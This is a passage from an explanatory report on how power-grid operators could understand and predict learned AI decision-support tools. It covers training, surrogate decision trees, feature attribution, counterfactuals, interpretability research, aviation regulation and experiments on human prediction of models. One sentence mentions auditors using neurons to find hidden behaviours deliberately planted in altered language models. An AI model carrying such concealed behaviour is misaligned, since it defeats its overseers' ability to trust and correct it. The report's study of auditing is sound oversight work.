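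Koster and colleagues propose taking this further by letting operators query the tool. They listened to TenneT operators thinking aloud in the control room and found that the operators' decisions depended on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. In the proposed design, an operator could keep the connections at one substation fixed and have the tool search again, or test a strategy made for one weather forecast against another. An operator who did this regularly might learn which changes make the tool switch strategies. Koster and colleagues have not tested whether the design helps operators understand the tool better.

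### Teaching operators to judge a learned tool

PNNL's human-factors team has developed training for people who will work with AI but have no technical background in it. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) lists example topics for the training, which are the fundamentals of AI and how to evaluate a model's performance, data quality, and robustness, meaning how well it performs in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Trainers can teach the course in general terms or adapt it to a particular tool.

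In the version for a particular tool, operators study part of the model's training data. They compare cases the model classified correctly with cases it got wrong, sort them, and note what each group has in common. An operator might find that most of the mistakes come from days with very low demand.

This differs from logic training in what it allows an operator to predict:

| | Logic training on a remedial action scheme | AI literacy training on a learned tool |
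|---|---|---|
| What operators study | The conditions that trigger the scheme and the equipment it trips | Cases that the tool got right and cases that it got wrong |
| What they can then predict | What the scheme will do in a given state of the grid | Whether the tool is likely to be right in a given kind of situation |
| When they need new training | When engineers change the rule | When developers retrain the tool, or when the grid changes enough to make the old cases a poor guide |

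Suppose a tool gives good advice in 95% of cases overall but in only 60% when several lines are out for maintenance. An operator who knows this can check its advice more carefully during maintenance. But when the tool recommends opening a particular line, the operator still can't tell whether that recommendation is good, and may be as surprised by it as someone who never took the course.

When a tool only gives advice, it may be enough for operators to know when to distrust it. They can then reject bad recommendations even if the tool's advice remains hard to explain. This argument is weaker when operators have only minutes to decide, and it fails if the tool's mistakes follow no pattern that a person could learn to recognise.

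Some evidence suggests that people can judge a model's reliability well. In work led by Corey Fallon, PNNL (2023) found that in some analyses a confidence score was twice as accurate when a person provided it. Such scores are meant to help with recommendations from systems someone else built, which Fallon said can be "a real head-scratcher". The result does not show that the literacy course works. To test that, researchers would have to compare operators who had taken the course with those who had not, measuring how well each group rejected bad advice without also rejecting good advice.

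### Measuring prediction and surprise

Neither the ACAT study nor the GridOptions study reports asking participants to predict what the tool would recommend, and neither counted automation surprises. ACAT's advice to cut off customers probably surprised the engineer, since it went against normal practice, but nobody recorded what he had expected before he saw it. The studies therefore provide more evidence about trust and usability than about mental models.

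PNNL has come closer to measuring mental models of rule-based automation. When operators from four utilities trained in its simulated control room, the trainer stopped periodically to ask what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next. One example question was how the amount of equipment a remedial action scheme was armed to trip would change during the day. The trainer rated the answers from 1 to 5. The exercise was meant to assess the operators' overall awareness of the situation, so a rating could not separate knowledge of the scheme from knowledge of the day's conditions.

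Fallon's team also plans to record which displays operators open after an event, and to compare them with an ideal sequence. One score is

content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of displays that appear in both sequences, FP the number of unnecessary ones the operator opened, and FN the number the operator missed. If the ideal sequence has four displays and an operator opens three of them plus one other, the score is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1), or 60%. A second score measures whether the operator opened the shared displays in the right order.

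Such a log could show whether operators using GridOptions look at the line loads before accepting a strategy. Like the eye-tracking studies of pilots, it would not show whether they understood what they looked at, because an operator can open the right table and misread it.

Prediction questions would be a more direct test, and trainers could use them even with a tool that nobody can explain. The trainer can check a prediction about a remedial action scheme by looking up the rule, and a prediction about a learned tool by running the tool on the same simulated grid. If the tool offers several strategies, an operator might expect one of them and be surprised by the rest, so the trainer could ask which substations the strategies will involve, or whether the tool will find any strategy that removes the overload.

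## Technical evidence: how much of a learned model's logic can be explained

To prepare operators for grid states that nobody has simulated, a trainer needs a description of a learned tool's behaviour that is short enough to teach and accurate enough to rely on. Researchers have several methods for producing such descriptions and have measured the accuracy of some of these methods.

### From measurements to a recommendation

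Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to relieve overloads on a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. A real control room handles a far larger grid, but the small one makes the calculation easier to follow:

1. The software lists the present measurements. They include how heavily each line is loaded, what each generator produces, how much each load consumes, and which busbar (the conductor that joins equipment inside a substation) each piece of equipment connects to. By the counts in the paper, the list has about 174 numbers.
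2. Each of 256 units, called neurons, multiplies every number on the list by a weight of its own, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve.
3. A second layer of 256 neurons does the same with the outputs of the first.
4. A last layer produces a score for each of 219 possible switching actions. A standard formula turns the scores s into probabilities: pₐ = exp(sₐ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

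In the simulation the network then switched the equipment itself. A decision-support tool would show the operator the most probable action.

With 174 inputs, the network has about 167,000 weights and other constants. Anyone with the file can print them all, but nobody has a short, accurate description of what a learned grid model does. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes the same problem in language models, where researchers know the arithmetic exactly but do not understand why it produces the behaviour they see.

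A computer can't find one by searching either, at least not as Rushby did with an autopilot model of at most 14 states. This grid has 57 connection points, with two for each line and one for each generator and load. If each can be on either of two busbars, there are 2⁵⁷ arrangements, or about 140,000 trillion, even if demand stays fixed. Many of them are illegal or would never occur, but far too many remain to list.

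The recommendation can also change without warning. Suppose the score is 4.02 for reconfiguring substation 8 and 4.00 for reconfiguring substation 3, and each extra megawatt of demand in one town narrows the gap by 0.01. If demand there rises by three megawatts, the tool recommends substation 3 instead. When an autopilot changes its behaviour, the mode annunciation usually changes too, but this network has no named modes to display. A designer could at least show the runner-up and its probability, so that the operator would know the choice was close.

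A tool that chose actions at random could add to the confusion by giving two different recommendations for the same grid state. The network chose this way during training, drawing each action according to its probability, and by the end the probabilities were still spread, on average, about as widely as in an even choice among four actions. Always showing the most probable action would prevent the inconsistency.

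### Four questions for a learned model

Mauro and colleagues' four questions about autopilot modes show which parts of the network's behaviour a course could cover.

| Question | What the developers know | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What does it control? | Which of 219 switching actions to take | Nothing important |
| Which data does it use? | Nine groups of measurements | How much each measurement counts in a particular recommendation |
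| What is its target? | A training score that rewards safe operation, spare line capacity and keeping the grid running, and penalises overloads, illegal actions and blackouts | Whether its recommendations serve that target in every state |
| What happens when it reaches the target, or can't? | It still produces a score for every action | Which action will come out on top, and whether that action will help |

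An autopilot in altitude capture stores its target altitude as a number, whereas the grid network's target existed only as its training score, and what the network learned can fall well short of that target. The network kept the grid running to the end of 37 of 100 three-week test periods, compared with only 3 when no switching was done. It had therefore learned something useful, though Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that its training had not fully converged.

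In one test scenario, the grid failed at about the same time whichever controller was used, so perhaps no available action could have saved it. An engineer can give an autopilot a rule for when no action would help, such as "hold the present altitude and sound an alert". The network has no such rule unless its developers add one, and it will rank 219 actions even if all of them are useless. Its training also skipped calm periods, so instructors should not assume anything about what it would recommend during them.

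### Feature attribution

Feature attribution assigns each measurement a share of the credit for a recommendation. A common version, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a tool uses only two measurements, and its score for one action depends on them like this:

| Demand | Line flow | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 0.2 |
| Today's | Typical | 0.5 |
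| Typical | Today's | 0.4 |
| Today's | Today's | 0.9 |

Today's demand adds 0.3 to the score if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added after the line flow, so its share is the average, 0.4. The line flow adds 0.2 if it is added first and 0.4 if it is added second, so its share is 0.3. The two shares sum to 0.7, the difference between the typical score and today's.

The shares always add up to the correct total, but the explanation can still mislead. The second row combines today's demand with a typical line flow, which may be physically impossible because demand drives the flow. A mental model should let an operator predict what the tool will recommend if demand rises by another five megawatts. The shares do not support that prediction because they compare today with a typical day.

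*Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022) applied SHAP and LIME to models that diagnose fouling in a nuclear plant's cooling-water system. LIME varies the inputs slightly around one case and fits a simple model to the results. In one example, a model diagnosed fouling with 82% confidence, and LIME charted which measurements counted for and against that diagnosis. One of the measurements, a motor temperature, rises every summer. A model could mistake this seasonal rise for a fault, and the chart would correctly show that the temperature influenced the diagnosis without revealing the mistake.

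Such charts can look convincing even when the model has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A vendor could check for this problem by generating explanations for an untrained copy of its tool. If an engineer finds them as sensible as the explanations for the trained tool, the latter are poor evidence of what the tool has learned.

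### Surrogate trees and what fidelity measures

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the learned one. To build theirs, Dmitruka and Freivalds ran the trained network and stored the states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each state they recorded three actions drawn from the network's probabilities. They then fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no checks that ends in an action, and limited it to 100 endings. For comparison they fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger trees.

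| | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Same action as the network's first choice | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Match within the top three choices | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Size (checks and endings) | 199 | 190,628 |
| Three-week tests completed, out of 100 (network: 37) | 59 | 59 |

The forest consists entirely of readable rules, but its 190,628 rules are too many to teach. The single tree is small enough to study, but operators who were taught it as an account of the network would learn the wrong first choice in 217 of every 1,000 stressed states.

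Even the 78.3% needs a baseline for comparison, because the network relied heavily on two actions. One branch near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts the more common of the two. When one action dominates, a surrogate can match most of a model's choices without capturing much of its logic. *ReShap* (2026), which also defines fidelity as agreement with the learned model's actions, reports an extreme case. In recorded play of two video games, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Road Runner*, one trained model never used more than a single action. A surrogate that always predicted that action would have scored 100% on those recordings.

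Rare events cause a similar problem. Suppose a tool makes 100,000 recommendations, 1,000 of them in stressed grid states. Overall fidelity F is then

F = 0.99 × F(calm) + 0.01 × F(stressed).

| Surrogate | Calm cases matched, of 99,000 | Stressed cases matched, of 1,000 | Overall fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in every stressed case | 99,000 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Right in every stressed case, wrong in 1,000 calm ones | 98,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
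| Matches Dmitruka and Freivalds's tree in stressed cases | 99,000 | 783 | 99.8% |

The two surrogates have the same score, but the first would be useless exactly when operators need it. Dmitruka and Freivalds avoided this problem by testing only on stressed states, which is why their figure looks low beside the 99% a vendor might quote. A buyer should ask for a separate fidelity figure for stressed states, and preferably one for each kind of stress.

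Even when the tree and the network choose the same action, they may do so for different reasons. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled each measurement in turn to see how much each model depended on it. The network depended most on the loading of one line, and the tree on which busbar one piece of equipment was connected to. The method is unreliable when measurements move together, as they do on a grid, so these rankings are approximate. But if they are roughly right, an operator who learned the tree's rules would often predict the network's action correctly but for the wrong reason. The prediction could fail when the line loading changed but the connections did not.

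### Using the surrogate instead

The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks more often than the neural network it imitated. Dmitruka and Freivalds offer several reasons: the tree always gives the same answer in the same state, it learned only from stressed states, and its checks suit a problem that mostly concerns which busbar each piece of equipment connects to.

This suggests discarding the network once it has produced the tree. The tree's rules would then be the tool's actual logic, with 100% fidelity by definition, and full logic training would be possible. The tree's hundred endings are fewer than the 289 rules for vertical modes on the MD-11, although reaching some of them takes as many as 18 checks.

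The idea has been tried only on this small grid, and in one scenario the tree completed the three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds therefore call it a candidate for decision support, not a certified controller. A tree can also perform worse than the network it imitates once it controls the system. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), on a different control task, a tree matched a network well on stored states. When it drove the system itself, it switched rapidly back and forth where the network had acted smoothly, a problem that a high score on recorded cases would not have revealed.

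### Counterfactual cases

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different recommendation. If x is the present state of the grid, a(x) is the recommended action and d measures the size of a change, the software looks for a state x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) while a(x′) ≠ a(x).

In the earlier example, the answer might be that the tool would choose substation 3 instead of substation 8 if demand in the town were three megawatts higher. An operator can use that directly, since demand may well rise that much in the next ten minutes. The answer is also true of the tool, because the software found it by running the tool itself rather than a surrogate, which might have got it wrong.

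The software also needs a grid simulator, because changing one town's demand alters the flows on many lines. x′ has to include all of those changes, or it describes an impossible grid. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), who work for the French grid company RTE, suggest that counterfactual reasoning could support an operator's deliberate thinking "if a simulator exists". This suggestion is part of their vision for a future assistant, not a test result.

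Each counterfactual covers one direction of change from one state. A drop in wind power or a line out for repair might also change the recommendation, and 174 measurements allow far too many combinations to show. An operator who collected a hundred counterfactuals would know a hundred points on the boundary between two recommendations but might still guess the next case wrong.

Operators may care more about a different "what if" question: what will happen on the grid if they follow or ignore the advice. A simulator such as eGridGPT's digital twin can answer it without anyone understanding the model behind the recommendation. According to Marot and colleagues, operators already explore most solutions by hand and check them in a simulation tool.

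### Does recent interpretability research change the picture?

The claim that nobody can explain a neural network may be going out of date. Anthropic (2023) described the single neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so researchers trained additional models to sort a network's activity into features that are easier to interpret. Several groups have since returned to studying neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as the learned features do.

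In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In preliminary audits of one open language model, roughly 90% of these outputs had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

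Two papers from November 2026 offer evidence that parts of a learned model's logic can be explained. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, examined what each neuron contributes to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Another model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

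Others are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number, for each word or word fragment. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, and an explanation would have to cover all of them.

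The most important objection for a control room comes from *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), which notes that one purpose of interpretability research was to predict what models do in situations outside their training data. A description of each neuron based on ordinary cases may not hold in such situations, for example when a storm takes out a combination of lines that nobody simulated.

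So far this work applies to grid models only indirectly, because it studies language and image models. A network like Dmitruka and Freivalds's has 512 neurons in its two middle layers, so a small team could examine every one, which would be impractical for a large language model. But people can read the text that activates a language model's neuron and recognise that it is about, say, the *Titanic*, whereas a grid neuron might respond to a weighted mixture of 174 measurements that operators have no word for.

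Labelling every neuron would still not give operators a usable rule, because each of the 219 scores adds up contributions from 256 neurons. The research may help vendors sooner than operators. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered language models. A vendor might use neurons in the same way to look for faults in a grid model before selling it. The findings apply more directly to control-room assistants built on language models, such as eGridGPT.

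### Pilots never needed the source code

A defender of learned tools can reply that this standard is too strict. Pilots learn what each autopilot mode does and when, without reading the source code. Grid operators could learn the same kind of thing about a learned tool, even if its weights remain unexplained.

The reply is right about what operators need, because memorising all 167,000 numbers would not help an operator predict the next recommendation.

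The comparison with aviation is weaker on the source of the operator's account. A pilot's account summarises written rules, which someone can check when the summary looks doubtful. Boeing's manual was unclear about the autothrottle's exception in HOLD, but an engineer could find the exception in the design. An account of a learned model summarises a sample of its behaviour. Suppose trainers believe that a tool never recommends opening a certain line during maintenance, and they find no exception in 3,000 simulated cases. The true rate of exceptions could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, and even that limit holds only for situations like the simulated ones. Trainers would have to repeat the test if the tool were retrained.

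Developers can make part of the explanation certain by putting written rules around the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend filters that block forbidden actions, checks against the loss of further equipment, a way of detecting uncertainty, and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a tool blocks every action that would cut off customers, simulates the rest, and displays only those that leave no line overloaded. An instructor could then teach that the tool never recommends cutting off customers and never shows a plan that failed the simulation, and both facts would stay true even if the network's weights changed.

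The operator would still not know which of the acceptable plans the tool will pick. This matters little when there is time to compare them. It matters more when the tool shows no plan, because the operator must then decide whether no switching plan would work or the learned model failed to propose one that would. The functional account therefore describes the tool's limits accurately but is much less reliable for predicting its choices.

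### How aviation regulators treat learned systems

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on explaining AI decisions in cockpits and control towers. The guidance separates the explanations developers and investigators need from those users need. EASA expects users to become less aware of the logic behind automatic decisions as AI gains authority, so it wants the system to explain its decisions during use. Aviation has usually relied on teaching pilots the logic beforehand, so this approach moves some of the explanation from training to the display.

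Several of EASA's objectives can be met without understanding the model's inner logic. The system should indicate a confidence level for an output and monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions for which the developer guarantees its performance. Developers should also provide a way to record the data investigators would need after an accident.

A warning that conditions are outside the tested range would partly make up for a grid tool's lack of mode annunciation. The warning would need to check combinations of measurements, since each line flow can be ordinary by itself while the combination is new. For this reason, EASA asks for checks on the distribution of inputs as well as their range. Agarwal and colleagues planned to study a similar check for nuclear plants.

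EASA followed this with its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not issued its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Dmitruka and Freivalds used.

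According to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposed rules would not allow a certified system to keep learning in operation. Developers would have to retrain it offline and document each update. This would help trainers because what they taught about a system would stay valid until a known date. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses.

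The European material is less specific about user training. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists training alongside alerting, override and recovery as part of a workable human role, and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA says the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that the EU's AI Act also requires staff to have sufficient AI literacy. None of these sources sets a minimum fidelity for explanations or specifies what a pilot must be able to predict. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how to meet many of EASA's objectives, because the agency does not prescribe tools or processes.

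The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter standard. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Dmitruka and Freivalds's network would probably fail that standard, but the decision tree they made from it might pass.

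## Experiments on how people form mental models of learned systems

Grid operators might learn to predict what a tool will do by watching it work, even if nobody can explain its weights. In some experiments, people try to predict a model's next output. In others, they predict only whether the output will be right, which may be enough for someone deciding whether to take the model's advice.

### Learning when a model is wrong

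A model's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) write this boundary as a function f, where f(x, h(x)) is true when the model's answer h(x) for a case x is correct, and false otherwise. They write the user's mental model as m(x′), which is true when the user trusts the model. Here x′ is the set of features the user can see, which may differ from those the model uses. Where f and m differ, the user either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. PNNL's AI literacy course tries to bring grid operators' mental models closer to the error boundary.

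Bansal and colleagues tested how people learn an error boundary by paying online workers to play a game. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that computed the right one. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing the answer earned nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when

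4p − 16(1 − p) > 0,

which means p must be above 80%. The researchers set the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't use their own knowledge to judge the objects. To earn money, they had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and began to distrust it on those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the worker behaved as if colour made no difference. Most of this worker's wrong decisions came before round 45.

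Workers earned more when a single condition described Marvin's mistakes, such as "red and square", than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally earned less as the number of visible features grew. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This probably also removed some who tried but failed to learn, so the results may be too optimistic.

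Consistency mattered too. The researchers varied how often Marvin was wrong when the condition held and when it did not:

| Errors when the condition held | Errors otherwise | Share of workers choosing the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose over time |
| 85% | 0% | Rose over time |
| 70% | 0% | Rose over time, though workers were slow to trust Marvin |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed close to 50% |

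The last result is the most relevant to real models, which usually make some mistakes everywhere and more in certain conditions. But the payments may partly explain it. When Marvin was wrong 15% of the time outside the condition, accepting a verdict there earned only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other versions, so workers lost very little by always computing the answer to be safe.

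Bansal and colleagues advise developers to prefer models whose errors are simple and consistent, sometimes even when those models are slightly less accurate. They also cite earlier work in which an update made a model more accurate but its users performed worse, because the new version made mistakes in cases where they had learned to trust the model. A grid company that retrains a tool could cause the same problem.

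Researchers have done little to extend these results. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still notes that few earlier studies compared patterns of AI error. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, found that researchers use the term "mental model" in different ways and measure mental models with different methods, which makes their results hard to combine.

### Teaching people where a model fails

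Trainers can also tell users about the error boundary during onboarding, so that users don't have to find it by losing money. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers first find the boundary through testing, then tell users how the system performs on particular groups of cases.

In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues automated this work. Their software looked for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too little or too much, and a language model wrote a description of each group. In a lesson, users first answered an example with the AI's answer available. They then learned whether they and the AI were right, read the description and looked through more examples from the group. Like guided exploration for pilots, this made people try a problem before being taught about it.

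The researchers tested onboarding on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photos with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a now outdated language model.

| Who answered | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
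| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, no lessons, but a note on each case about whether to rely on it | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Lessons raised joint accuracy on the photos by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points but did not improve it on the exam questions. The gain on the photos is hard to attribute to the descriptions, because another group that practised on examples with feedback, but read no descriptions, reached 80.4%. That was 2.2 points below the group that had lessons, a difference that could easily be chance with about 50 people in each group.

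Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why onboarding had failed on the exam questions. They first checked whether the language model had weaknesses worth teaching, using two measures for any group of cases:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

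Suppose a grid tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are bad. If 200 of the recommendations come during maintenance, and 40 of those are bad, then maintenance has a coverage of 80% (40 of the 50 bad recommendations) and an error ratio of 0.25 (40 bad to 160 good). Operators who took extra care only during maintenance would check most of the bad recommendations closely, but only a fifth of all recommendations. A group with high coverage and a low error ratio is less useful, because a warning about it would apply to too much good advice.

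Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least one time in three. They found such groups, so a lack of patterns did not explain the failure. The descriptions were a more likely cause. Those from Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged above 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the known weaknesses, and descriptions scoring 3 often left out something important. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in five of seven comparisons.

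They also questioned whether joint accuracy measures what people had learned. Someone may know that the AI is bad at a question and still be unable to answer it. People working alone got only about half of the exam questions right, so those who distrusted the AI often had no better answer of their own. A grid operator is better able to work without the AI. The engineer who tested ACAT, for example, solved most scenarios without it. Onboarding might therefore do more for joint performance in a control room than it did on the exam questions.

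To measure learning directly, Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the descriptions from the 2023 study and asked again. Eighteen people got better at anticipating the model's failures. The average gain was 20 percentage points for people without graduate-level training in computer science and 11 for the others. But participants saw the same questions both times, and no comparison group answered them twice without the lessons, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about the questions again.

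The lessons also misled people. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Each figure is based on few answers. Participants seem to have applied the descriptions they were taught to questions that did not clearly match them. An operator taught that a tool is unreliable "during maintenance" could make a similar mistake if the real problem was the loss of one type of connection.

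Better models may also be harder to describe in this way. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five weaknesses that met the threshold, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but developers may fix the obvious weaknesses first and leave scattered errors that no short lesson could cover.

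### Do explanations help people predict?

A user can know where a model fails without being able to predict what it will do next. Researchers test this ability to predict with forward simulation, in which people study some of a model's decisions and then predict new ones.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a carefully controlled experiment in which 200 people with university degrees saw a series of jagged curves that a supposed AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or an added valley. The curves had many other peaks and valleys, so coloured shading marked the stretch that mattered. The shading did not reveal the class, and participants had to work out what to look for in the shaded stretch.

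The study used no actual AI, so the researchers knew the true reason for every decision. They could therefore make the explanation wrong by an exact amount, by shifting the shading until only part of it covered the correct stretch. Each person practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| How much of the shading was in the right place | Average correct predictions | People who could name the right feature afterwards |
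|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, but at 70% and below the explanations were almost useless. Nobody in the two groups at those levels predicted more than 75% of the classes correctly. Even perfect explanations helped only some people. In the first group, some participants predicted very well, but many others did little better than guessing.

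These percentages measure the position of the shading, so they are not comparable with the 78.3% fidelity of Dmitruka and Freivalds's decision tree. But they show that an explanation can be mostly right and still fail to help people predict. Participants typically spent only about 12 minutes on the study, and more practice might have helped. The task was also designed so that they could not draw on outside knowledge, whereas a grid operator knows a great deal about power flows.

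Some people predicted accurately but gave the wrong answer when Baer and colleagues asked which pattern the AI was using. This is another reason to test prediction and explanation separately, as with the pilots in the 737 simulator.

Explanations in words have given more encouraging results. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question and a language model's answer, then asked what the model would say to a slightly different question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted the second answer more accurately when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer.

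This happened even though such explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer. An explanation that mentions a cheetah's top speed shows the reader which facts the model has available, and the reader can use them to guess how it will answer the question about the sports car. Explanations might likewise help operators predict a control-room assistant built on a language model, such as eGridGPT. But the study's questions were about general knowledge, where a reader can often predict the model's answer by working out the right one. That strategy fails when the tool is wrong, which is when an operator most needs to predict it.

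Explanations have so far done little to improve people's decisions, although better prediction should also lead to better decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. In its comparison of AI advice with and without explanations, which covered 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of 0.9 points.

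The better studies found even less:

| Risk of bias in the study | Gain from adding explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no clear difference either.

Haag's results are more relevant to displays than to training. He included only studies in which people saw explanations while making a decision, and excluded those that gave explanations after a task to help with later ones, as a course would. The studies also measured correct classifications, so they don't show whether people became better at predicting the model without changing their decisions.

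### Feeling that one understands

People do reliably report that explanations help. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts explaining a model's decisions, with and without a language model's written commentary. They rated their understanding and trust higher with the commentary. This held in all the main analyses, including one limited to the 75 people who passed attention checks.

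In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding correlated with their prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. People who had received poor explanations could not reliably tell this from how well they felt they understood. A grid company that asked operators whether they understood a new tool could therefore get reassuring answers from people who would predict its behavior badly.

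*Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews how this false confidence can arise. People tend to treat an explanation of one decision as a rule about the whole model, and a simplified explanation can make them overestimate what they know. For instance, an operator might read that high demand in one town led a tool to recommend splitting a substation, and conclude that the tool always recommends this when demand there is high. That rule could be false even though the explanation was true of the one case.

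In a study of loan decisions, by contrast, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who saw counterfactual explanations reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who saw no explanation. They may have been right to feel less sure, or the counterfactuals may have been harder to read. Finding out which would require testing how well they could predict the AI's outputs.

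### Air traffic controllers and plant operators

Most of these participants were members of the public recruited online. Air traffic controllers are a better comparison for grid operators because they are also certified professionals who monitor a network and often have minutes to decide. In the European MAHALO project, controllers worked with machine-learning advice that varied in transparency and in how closely it matched the controller's own style.

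Varying both is a good idea, because a person can accept advice without understanding the system. A controller who likes to solve conflicts by turning the slower aircraft will readily accept a system that does the same. Matching a tool to its user should therefore make surprises rarer, even if the user's mental model is no better. But the remaining surprises could be worse, because the user would have had little practice at questioning the tool. Matching would also be a practical problem on the grid, where operators work in shifts and one operator's familiar solution may look odd to the next.

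In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues worked with people who run a 900-megawatt unit at the Boxberg coal plant in Germany. Their tool looks for abnormal conditions with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input, in this case sensor readings from normal operation. When something is wrong in the plant, the network still produces readings close to normal ones, so the tool scores how abnormal the situation is by the gap between the network's output and the real readings.

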